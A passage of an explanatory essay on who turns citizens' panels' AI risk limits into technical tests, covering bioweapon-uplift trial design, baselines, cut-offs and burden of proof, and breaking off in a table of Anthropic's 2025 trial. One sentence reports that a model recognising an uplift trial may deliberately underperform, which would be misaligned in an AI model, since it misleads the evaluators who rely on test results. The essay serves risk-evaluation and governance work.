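# Who Turns Citizens' AI Risk Limits into Technical Tests

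## What a citizen panel can decide, and what is left to others

Governments and civic organisations sometimes ask a group of ordinary people, usually picked by lottery, to study a public question and recommend what to do about it. These groups are called citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries or citizens' panels, and "panel" here covers all of them. Campaigners and researchers have lately proposed that panels consider how much risk society should accept from the most capable artificial intelligence models. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call such models frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that can do a wide variety of tasks at or beyond the level of the most advanced systems.

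A panel can state its goal in ordinary words. For example, it might conclude that a model must give "no meaningful uplift to novice bioweapon makers", where uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. A voter or a minister can understand that goal, but a laboratory testing a model against it also needs to know who counts as a novice, which harmless task can stand in for making a weapon (a proxy), what to compare the model's help with, such as internet access alone (the baseline), and what number separates a pass from a fail (the cut-off). Together these choices make a criterion, a measurable rule that sorts test results into passes and fails. Translation is the work of turning the goal into a criterion, and the translator is whoever does it.

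### How a lottery panel works

*Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) describes how members were chosen for the French-speaking Swiss assembly on AI of November 2025. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses, and the organisers wrote to all of them. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 members from these volunteers, weighting each person's chance so that the group would resemble the region in age, sex, education and political leaning.

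The weighting matters because volunteers are not typical. People with a university-level education made up 44.0% of those who answered and 49.2% of those who volunteered. The draw brought the share down to 37.5%, but it could not select anyone from the roughly nine in ten households that never replied.

Panel members are chosen by lottery partly because of the incentives this gives them. Claudia Chwalisz, who runs an organisation that promotes assemblies, argues in Denizen's podcast episode *Citizen's Assemblies with Claudia Chwalisz* that members have no re-election to think about and no campaign to finance, which gives lobbyists less leverage. Somebody still has to brief the members. In the Swiss case, the EPFL AI Center organised the event, helped to pay for it and supplied the professor who gave the opening lecture. Members rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and on average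 they left with a more favourable view of AI than they arrived with. This doesn't prove that the centre slanted the event, but experts can influence a panel's goal before anyone starts translating it into technical tests.

### Goals, thresholds and tests

Limits on AI come in several forms, which people often confuse. The table shows these forms for the bioweapon goal, using wording and numbers that are only illustrative.

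| Form | What it fixes | Bioweapon example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The limit in ordinary words | No meaningful uplift to novice bioweapon makers |
| Risk threshold | How likely and how severe a harm may be | Release must not raise the yearly chance that someone acquires a biological weapon by more than 0.01 percentage points |
| Capability threshold | What a model is able to do | The model can guide an untrained person through all the main steps of producing a dangerous pathogen |
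| Evaluation | How to find out | Novices try harmless laboratory tasks, some with the model and some with the internet alone |
| Criterion | Which result is a failure | The model fails if the assisted group completes twice as many tasks as the other |

Other industries use risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators can work with such a figure because aircraft have a long record of flights and failures, but frontier models have no comparable record. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a workshop held with the UK AI Security Institute, lists the obstacles: the systems are new and keep changing, there is little data on past incidents, and a general-purpose model can cause harm in too many ways to count.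 Some participants objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

Developers have therefore turned to capability thresholds, which they can check by testing the model. Koessler and colleagues treat capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk. For example, if a model could help people make a bioweapon, the risk of deaths also depends on how many people want such a weapon, whether they can get access to the model, and how well prepared society is. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is even easier to measure but less directly related to harm. The EU's AI Act uses it as a first filter and places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

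They advise using the two kinds of threshold in sequence. A company or regulator first defines the risk it will accept. It then builds a risk model, which describes how a capability could lead to harm, and uses it to find the level of capability at which risk would exceed the limit unless the developer added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which is the main basis for day-to-day decisions. The risk threshold should inform the capability threshold but not mechanically determine it, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable and a hard limit would tempt companies to produce low ones. They still think it is worthwhile to set a risk threshold, because a company that has named its acceptable risk in advance will find it harder to decide, once a model is finished, that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

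They also hold that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, and that society needs to discuss what level of risk it will accept. A panel is one way to hold that discussion, but the second step would still be needed. Drawing the risk map takes expert knowledge, as well as decisions about which routes to harm to include and how cautious to be where evidence is missing. Participants at the OECD workshop identified moving between risk and capability thresholds as a separate difficulty, which can affect whether a threshold is valid.

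The bioweapon goal can be read in two ways. Read literally, it concerns what the model does for a novice, which makes it close to a capability threshold. But the members who wrote it were presumably worried about people dying, which is a matter of risk. A model that would give novices a lot of help, but that only a few vetted laboratories can use, breaks the limit on the first reading and may satisfy it on the second. The translator has to choose a reading before designing any test.

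### Who sets the limits now

At present, developers set most risk thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to the voluntary commitments in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more organisations had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures its models' risks and at what point it would find them intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, and to take input from trusted actors, including home governments, "as appropriate". According to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the thresholds mark the risks that each company itself deems intolerable.

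The commitments let a company define its threshold by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks built on capability thresholds, often loosely worded, and Koessler and colleagues found it unclear whether these thresholds kept risk at an acceptable level. They also noticed that the companies paid more attention to whether a capability could cause large-scale harm than to how likely that harm was.

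The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for AI help with building biological and chemical weapons. Two and a half years later, on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still described a company making important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

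That essay is a good example of how developers now divide the question. OpenAI wrote that how far AI should exceed human intelligence is something "society must answer". In the same text, the company proposed perplexity as the yardstick and said the first criterion should cover how well people can monitor the model. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word or piece of a word. OpenAI wants to use it alongside other evaluations, but on its own it is about as indirect a measure of bioweapon risk as training compute. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the same metric. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) noted that his proposal did not settle what milestone developers would have to reach, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

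Legislation could move the decision to public bodies, though developers are writing early drafts of that legislation too. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) described a confidential draft bill, obtained by Politico, in which Anthropic proposed that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These figures cover only severity, which is one half of a risk threshold. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported critics' objection that technology firms would be dictating how many deaths are acceptable. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), set out broader principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that these include mandatory safety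 thresholds and government authority to block models that independent testers find unsafe. Such a law would still need someone to choose the thresholds.

### Where a panel fits

Citizen panels suit some parts of governing frontier AI better than others. They can decide what a society values and how much danger it will accept for the sake of those values, because technical expertise cannot settle these questions and the decisions can wait for a few weekends of discussion. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate did something similar when its members worked out policies to meet a national emissions target and debated who should carry the burden.

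Finding out why a model misbehaved is better left to specialists. The work takes expert knowledge, investigators may have only hours, and the details could help an attacker if dozens of people learned them. In an emergency, officials have to act quickly, but a panel that met beforehand can tell them which measures they may and may not take. Afterwards, a panel can judge whether the institutions behaved legitimately by the standards the public had set.

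This suggests bringing citizens in at the beginning, to state values and acceptable risk, and again at the end, to review conduct, while leaving technical diagnosis to experts. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026), who has worked on governance at Meta and now works at IBM, proposes a similar division, in which the public defines values and priorities and experts provide the technical implementation. He expects this to let experts solve technical problems without constant political fights.

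The arrangement is sensible for the tasks it covers, but writing the criteria does not fit neatly into any of them. It takes some knowledge of laboratory work and statistics to decide that a doubling of novices' success is "meaningful" and a rise of one tenth is not. That is also a decision about how much danger to accept, which the panel was convened to judge. If experts make it as part of implementation, the citizens may not learn of it until they return for the review, when the model could already have been in use for months.

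*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes a more ambitious design that would keep citizens involved. Parallel juries would work on different parts of the problem, one of them on safety review, and could reconvene quickly as the technology changes. The proposal rests partly on experience in the European Union, where ten citizens' panels have brought together about 2,000 randomly selected people. That experience does not show that a jury could understand a bioweapon evaluation, or that a laboratory could safely share one with it.

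### What panels on AI have decided so far

The Swiss members chose their own issues and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a label for human-made work and a levy on providers whose products cause lasting job losses. They came closest to setting a limit in their preamble, where they asked for control over AI rather than dependence on it, and for restrictions on the decisions that systems may take by themselves. They attached no measure to these requests. They also asked for an independent audit body to check compliance with good-practice criteria, but left the criteria for others to write.

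In November 2026, about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU member states finished a three-month panel on democratic resilience, with AI as one topic among many. According to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, they gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, which will "inform" its work. Rose names two American examples meant to channel public views into policy, the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that a one-day stakeholder assembly in Edinburgh gathered 99 people and produced recommendations on skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. AI companies have also run their own public-input exercises.

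International plans are less advanced. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were setting up a global assembly, with climate as its first subject. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants citizen deliberation to be part of international AI governance. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has offered the most detailed scheme, which starts with a quick online consultation, followed by live online deliberation and then national assemblies that feed into a global one. She says the result would bind states only through reputation, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, with no court to enforce it. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she adds that the machinery for national assemblies exists and has been tested but lacks a mandate.

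As far as published accounts show, no citizen panel had set a binding limit for a frontier model by the end of November 2026. Evidence on how such limits might be translated into technical tests must therefore come from related cases: thresholds that developers wrote for themselves, a safety goal that nuclear regulators turned into numbers, and projects in which companies or researchers turned citizens' judgements into rules.

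In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give independent evaluators access much like an employee's. Landemore (2026) points out in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, that these evaluators would be judging against "risk thresholds the labs themselves define". A panel could give them a different limit, but only as a sentence like the one about novice bioweapon makers. That leaves open who would turn the sentence into the laboratory's test.

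## The choices between a sentence and a test

To turn "no meaningful uplift to novice bioweapon makers" into a test, the translator has to define the novice, the baseline and the cut-off. They also have to decide which part of the work to test, what to score, whether the model's safeguards stay on, how hard testers should try to bring out its abilities, and what happens when the evidence is unclear. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) put decisions of this kind in the planning stage of risk management, and point out that this stage determines how people measure success and how much risk they accept.

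Three studies published in 2026 made these decisions differently. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

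Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, described how a developer itself turned a risk limit into a test. The team, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, asked 527 non-experts to play an invented character and plan an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which ones a model had helped with.

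| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | At most two weeks' hands-on experience of the techniques | Little or no experience of complex biological experiments | For biology, at least one college-level course but no completed degree |
| Baseline | Internet, with AI tools blocked | Internet, with AI tools forbidden | Internet, through an ordinary search engine |
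| What testers scored | Finished laboratory tasks | Answers to problems | Written plans |
| Result for biology | 0.79 times as many people finished with AI | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | No "material" uplift |

### Two ways to count uplift

Uplift compares the share of novices who succeed without the model, p0, with the share who succeed with it, p1. It can be expressed as a ratio, p1/p0, or a difference, p1 − p0. The table compares two invented models, each tested on a different task.

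| | Without the model (p0) | With the model (p1) | Ratio (p1/p0) | Difference (p1 − p0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1% | 4% | 4 | 3 points |
| Model Y | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 20 points |

Model X fails a rule against doubling novices' success, while Model Y passes it. Under a rule against raising success by more than ten percentage points, Model X passes and Model Y fails. The two rules can also give opposite results on real data. In one of the Hong trial's laboratory tasks, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a ratio of about 1.25 and a difference of 13.5 points. Taken at face value, that result passes the first rule and fails the second.

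If 1,000 novices try each task, Model X leads to 30 extra successes and Model Y to 200. A panel that worries about the number of attacks should care more about the difference in success rates than about their ratio. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in risk in absolute terms for this reason, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The ratio is still useful because p0 in a trial depends on how easy the testers made the task, and nobody knows how often real attackers would succeed.

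The word "uplift" can also mislead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. In the Hong trial, for example, the main outcome had a ratio below one and a negative difference.

### Who counts as a novice

The definition of "novice" determines who can be recruited for a test. Developers usually mean someone with some technical background, though most readers probably picture someone with no scientific training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, an issue brief from an industry body, lists the wording its member companies were using in May 2025. OpenAI's novice was anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", and Anthropic's was someone with a basic education in science or engineering. Gupta and colleagues excluded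 people with no relevant education as well as people with a lot. Half of the participants in the Hong trial came from biological fields.

Suppose that access to a model raises the success rate on a task from 0% to 1% among people with no science education, and from 10% to 25% among second-year biology students. A translator who recruits the first group would report a rise of 1 percentage point, and one who recruits the second would report a rise of 15. Both could truthfully say that they had tested novices. In one task, Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that the model's effect depended on earlier biology experience, but their trial was too small to be conclusive.

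A definition of a novice also has to include time and money. Anthropic's wording assumed that the attacker had funding and up to a year. The participants in the Hong trial had 39 four-hour sessions, and Gupta and colleagues' would-be biological attacker had a budget of $7,500. A model that mainly saves time might show a large effect after two months and a small one after a year, when the unassisted group has caught up.

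The choice also leaves out experts. A model that gives beginners little help but trained biologists a great deal would meet the panel's goal as written. The Frontier Model Forum reports full consensus only on measuring help to low-skilled people, although several companies have separate thresholds for experts. A translator who notices the gap would have to go back to the panel, because extending the limit to experts changes the goal.

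### The baseline

p0 depends on what the comparison group may use. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, describe two early studies that differed on this point. In the first, from 2023, small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack, and the researchers concluded that the technology would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible. They had no group working with the internet alone, so they could not calculate any uplift. The research institute RAND then randomly assigned teams either to the internet or to the internet plus a model. It found no significant difference between their plans.

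Even "the internet alone" now takes some effort to arrange. Hong and colleagues had to block chatbots and the AI summaries in search results, using filters on both the devices and the network. They also stopped participants from asking anyone for help online. Few people in 2026 use the internet that way. If a translator lets the comparison group search the web normally, p0 includes some AI help and the measured uplift shrinks.

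The larger question is whether the baseline should deliberately include earlier AI models. Marginal risk is the risk that a new model adds to what would exist without it, while absolute risk is the total. A goal about uplift concerns marginal risk, so its meaning depends on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists several possible baselines, including the state of the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model.

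If the baseline changes with each release, the limit can drift upwards. Suppose 2% of novices would succeed at a task using the internet but no AI, and a model fails if it at least doubles the baseline rate. Four hypothetical models are then released in turn, each 50% more helpful than the last.

| Model | Novices who succeed | Ratio to the previous model | Ratio to the internet without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
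| None | 2% | – | 1 |
| A | 3% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 4.5% | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| C | 6.75% | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| D | 10.1% | 1.5 | 5.1 |

Every model passes when compared with its predecessor, but only Model A passes against the internet alone. By Model D, five times as many novices succeed as at the start, although no developer has broken the rule.

Competition can cause the same drift. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that standards may collapse suddenly, when one company's defection leads others to weaken their protections, or erode through small increases in risk that nobody notices. Koessler and colleagues add that a company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do the same. They found it unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether it should include the company's own.

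The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models that anyone can download and modify, holds that such a model adds minimal risk if it merely repeats what people can already do cheaply elsewhere. This is right about a single release, since blocking one copy of a freely available model protects nobody. But it doesn't tell a panel whether the overall danger is still acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially, and it calls judging each open release against the last one a "slippery slope".

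Developers have not settled on one baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of their policies, found that developers did not consistently say which kind they used. In the Frontier Model Forum's list, OpenAI compared its models with the tools of 2021 and Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, while Amazon compared them with other public research and tools. The Forum says that a fixed year guards against a "shifting goalpost" but may be too rigid as the world changes. Testers also can't give anyone the internet of 2021, so they have to imitate or estimate it.

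A translator could ask for both figures and compare the ratio to the internet without AI with the panel's limit. The ratio to the best available model would show officials how much they would gain by stopping this particular release.

### Which stage, and what to score

Making a weapon takes many steps, and almost every test covers only some of them. Gupta and colleagues gave their participants an agent and a target, and graded the plan from obtaining supplies to carrying out the attack. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and tested the remaining steps as separate tasks. Peppin and colleagues warn that access to information is usually only an early stage, and recommend studying the whole chain.

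Whether a model stays within a limit can depend on which stage testers measure. Suppose the model helps with only one step, raising success there from 30% to 60%, and one attempt in ten gets through all the other steps. Success over the whole chain then rises from 3% to 6%. The success rate doubles in both cases, but it rises by 30 percentage points for the single step and 3 for the chain. The model would therefore exceed a ten-point limit if testers measured only that step, but not if they measured the whole chain.

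Small effects can also compound across steps. Suppose instead that the model makes success 1.3 times as likely at each of four steps. The model would comply with a rule against doubling at every step, yet success over all four steps would be 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or nearly 2.9, times as likely. Both examples assume that the steps are independent, which may not be true of real projects.

After choosing the stage, the translator chooses the kind of performance to score. The Hong and Zhang studies both gave novices models such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain much of the gap between 0.79 and 4.16. The participants and the time allowed also differed, but a large part of the gap probably arises because one study tested written answers and the other tested laboratory work. For models of that generation, a translator who chose written answers would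 have reported a fourfold gain, while one who chose laboratory work would have reported no clear gain.

Experts disagree about which of these is closer to the real danger. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that information may not be enough without laboratories and materials. In October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak argued in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people rely too much on inexperience as a defence, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, a laboratory trial with a short deadline would understate how much of the barrier a model removes by supplying the missing knowledge.

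A test's result also depends on how finely it is scored. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with AI was ahead on 21 of them but behind on the main outcome. A criterion that counted progress would have shown a modest but consistent benefit.

A test that uses several measures also needs a rule for combining them. Gupta and colleagues had experts judge whether the model's instructions were as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. The model crossed the threshold if at least 10% of the sampled conversations reached that level. It did so for all four kinds of weapon, with 19% for biology and 69% for chemistry. But to fail overall, the model had to cross the threshold on every measure, including material uplift, and it did so only for radiological weapons. If crossing any one threshold had been enough, the model would have failed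 in every domain on the same data.

### Safeguards and effort

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they often add classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block harmful exchanges. A test with the classifiers on measures what an ordinary user could obtain, while a test with them off measures what someone could get after stealing the model or finding a way around its protections. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, so blocking can't explain their low result. In the Zhang study, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the safeguards.

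Amazon's model failed its first test because it showed material uplift for radiological weapons. The company then added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content filter, and the model passed a second test with the same criteria. That may be a fair result if people can use the model only through Amazon's own service. But if anyone can download the model, they can retrain it, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that such changes can weaken safety protections further. The criterion therefore has to specify how the developer will release the model, which the panel's sentence does not.

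Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by giving it better instructions or useful tools. Ordinary users often do this badly. In the Zhang study, the models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. In the Hong trial, participants had four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of those with access to AI never uploaded an image to a model. Those who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers checked this.

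Translators can treat novices' clumsiness in two ways. If the goal concerns novices as they are, the test should include it. If the goal concerns what a determined novice might achieve, testers should coach the participants, or at least report the model's own score beside theirs. The same model could pass under the first approach and fail under the second.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that a model that recognises an uplift trial may perform below its ability, and suggests this as a possible reason for a dip in the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Testers can learn little from a low score until they have ruled this out.

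Finally, a test result goes out of date quickly. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the Hong trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that the 2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and coped worse with badly worded questions. They expect a trial with newer models could show more uplift. A translator should therefore say which model a result covers and when testers have to repeat the test.

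### The cut-off

Testing for "meaningful" uplift requires a number. The Frontier Model Forum found that every company's threshold used an ambiguous word like "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which left developers to judge how much uplift was acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised one framework, whose wording matches Amazon's, for promising to measure "material uplift" without defining it. Gupta and colleagues supplied a definition in July 2026, and Anthropic has also used numerical cut-offs in its trials.

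Their definition requires the improvement in plans to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, and to be at least 10% of the scale's range. That is one point on a scale from 0 to 10, or ten percentage points where experts estimate an attack's chance of success. The threshold applies to the absolute difference, so a rise from 40% to 60% is large enough to count, but a rise from 1% to 4% is not.

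This makes it almost impossible for a model to fail on some of the measures. By the lowest of the experts' average ratings, biological plans made with the model's help had a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. That rating cannot have risen by the ten percentage points needed to fail, even if the model's help multiplied the estimated chance by ten. The model could still have failed on the accuracy and completeness of the plans, which Gupta and colleagues also scored. But a panel concerned about rare catastrophes might be surprised that the model could not have failed on the measure closest to its concern.

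The tests also contain cut-offs, which outsiders are less likely to notice. In the Hong trial, participants passed one core task by producing a certain quantity of material. After the laboratory work had finished, the researchers cut the required quantity to a fifth of the original. They explained that they had given participants only small amounts to work with, and set the new level by what their own staff could achieve. They did not yet know who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen a figure to favour one side. Still, the change decided who counted as successful, and with only nine successes in the trial, one or two people could have altered the ratio considerably.

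Whether the AI group's advantage in one task was statistically significant depended on whom the analysis counted. Among everyone who entered the trial, the AI group's success rate was 68.8%, compared with 55.3% for the other group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. Among those who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant.

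### Who has to prove what

Statisticians express a trial's uncertainty as an interval, a range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. For the main outcome of the Hong trial, the ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models may have cut novices' success to about a quarter, or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also ran an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The two intervals come from different calculations and end at the same figure by coincidence.

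Suppose the criterion says that a model fails if it doubles novices' success. The verdict on this trial then depends on who has to prove their case:

| Rule | Main outcome (0.24 to 2.62) | Post-hoc estimate (0.74 to 2.62) |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes unless testers prove some uplift | Pass, because the interval includes 1 | Pass, because the interval includes 1 |
| The model fails unless the developer rules out a doubling | Fail, because the interval includes 2 | Fail, because the interval includes 2 |

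Both rows use the same data. A third rule might go by the best estimate, which would pass the model because 1.4 is less than 2. But if the panel thought any help at all was too much, a rule based on what is more likely than not would fail the model, because the post-hoc analysis put the probability of some increase at 85.5%.

The two rules also give developers different incentives. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When testers have to prove uplift, a trial that weak makes the model more likely to pass, so the developer gains nothing by paying for a larger one. The developer has a reason to pay for a larger trial when it has to rule out a doubling, because a weak trial makes the model more likely to fail.

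The second rule may require a much larger trial. Hong and colleagues chose the size of theirs by assuming that 18.8% of people would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, but the real figures were far lower. If about 6% finish in both groups, a rough calculation suggests that testers would need around 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. That is more than six times the size of this trial, which took eight weeks in a specially equipped laboratory.

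*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes that such studies will mostly be too small to reach conventional statistical significance, and that evaluators should combine the numbers with what they observe. The Frontier Model Forum likewise recommends combining evidence from several evaluations, though it admits that nobody knows which combination is enough. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide who has the burden of proof, and therefore what happens when the combined evidence is unclear.

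Gupta and colleagues' definition uses the first rule. A model shows material uplift only if the improvement is statistically significant, after a correction that makes the standard stricter as the number of comparisons grows. The improvement must also appear both when people write a plan from scratch and when they improve an old one. These precautions reduce false alarms but make it easier to miss a real effect. Researchers would accept that trade in a drug trial, where a false claim of benefit does harm, but in a safety test the greater danger is missing a real effect.

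The panel's sentence fits either rule, so a translator who hears nothing more from the panel will have to choose between them. Its members could have said which error worried them more without knowing any statistics.

### Whether the test measures what the panel meant

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes the serious ethical limits on "live-fire" trials of harmful tasks. Testers cannot ethically run an experiment to count how many novices build a weapon, for example, so they have to use proxies. A body of theory covers how to choose them.

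The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Robin Gregory distinguish three kinds of measure in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005). A natural measure counts the thing itself, such as deaths. A constructed measure is a scale made for the purpose, such as experts' marks out of ten. A proxy measure counts something else that people believe is related to the objective, as completed laboratory tasks do here. Keeney and Gregory recommend that a measure be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational (people can obtain the information in practice) and understandable.

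These qualities often conflict. The yearly risk of a biological attack would be a direct metric, but nobody can measure it reliably. Answers to biology questions are easy to collect and mark, but they are weak evidence of whether someone could do the work. The Hong trial is more direct but less comprehensive, since its participants never had to find materials or join the steps together.

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), the computer scientists Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach ask a related question about computing systems. Many of the things that such systems claim to measure, such as a person's risk of reoffending, are constructs, meaning ideas that nobody can observe directly. Researchers have to infer them from something observable, and that step relies on assumptions. Validity is the degree to which the measurement captures the construct. "Uplift to novice bioweapon makers" is a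 construct in this sense, and some of their tests of validity apply to it:

- **Does the measure cover the whole idea?** A test of written plans leaves out the physical work, and a laboratory trial may leave out the planning.
- **Do different measures of the same idea agree?** A ratio of 4.16 on one and 0.79 on another suggests that they measure different things, or that at least one measures the idea badly.
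- **Does the measure predict what it should?** Nobody can compare test scores with later attacks, because there are too few attacks.
- **What happens when people use the measure?** Once a score decides whether a company may release a product, the company has a reason to improve the score, which may not reduce the danger by the same amount.

The last point bears on Amazon's second test. Amazon had aimed its added training at the weaknesses found in the first test, and the second test used the same criteria. The model may have become safer in general, or only on the kinds of plan the testers had examined. Testing it on scenarios the developer had not seen would help show which.

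A scoring detail can also undermine a test's validity. One step in the Hong trial required participants to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely at a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for any materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having asked for the correct ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had asked for several items, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on work is therefore about 21% if measured against the 56, but 41% if measured against the 29. The lower rate makes practical skill look like the main obstacle, while the higher rate suggests that bad advice from the models explains part of the failure, and newer models can correct that.

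Keeney and Gregory's last quality, that people should be able to understand a measure, matters especially when the goal comes from citizens. A panel member could compare the criterion "The model fails if twice as many novices finish the tasks with it as without it" with what the panel intended. Most members could not do that with a rank-sum test corrected for multiple comparisons and a minimum effect of 10% of the range. They would need someone to explain that this rule can miss a tenfold rise in a small probability, and the person best able to explain that will often be the one who wrote the rule.

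## The numbers developers have chosen, and how they changed

Developers already make these choices for their own safety frameworks, and Anthropic has published more detail than most about how it does so. In May 2025 it published its cut-offs for uplift in planning a biological attack, along with the scores of the people it had tested. Its July 2026 report on a newer model included no trial with people and no cut-off for uplift. Over the same period, Anthropic barely changed the wording of its threshold for help to beginners but rewrote a separate threshold for novel weapons.

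### The trial of May 2025

When a developer releases a model, it reports its safety tests in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 explains how the company tested the models against its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These safeguards, which Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), include filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model.

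This threshold is close to the panel's goal about novice bioweapon makers, so the trial is an example of turning such a goal into a technical test. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources. The other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a rubric covering the main steps.

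| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 | 17 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 | 38 |

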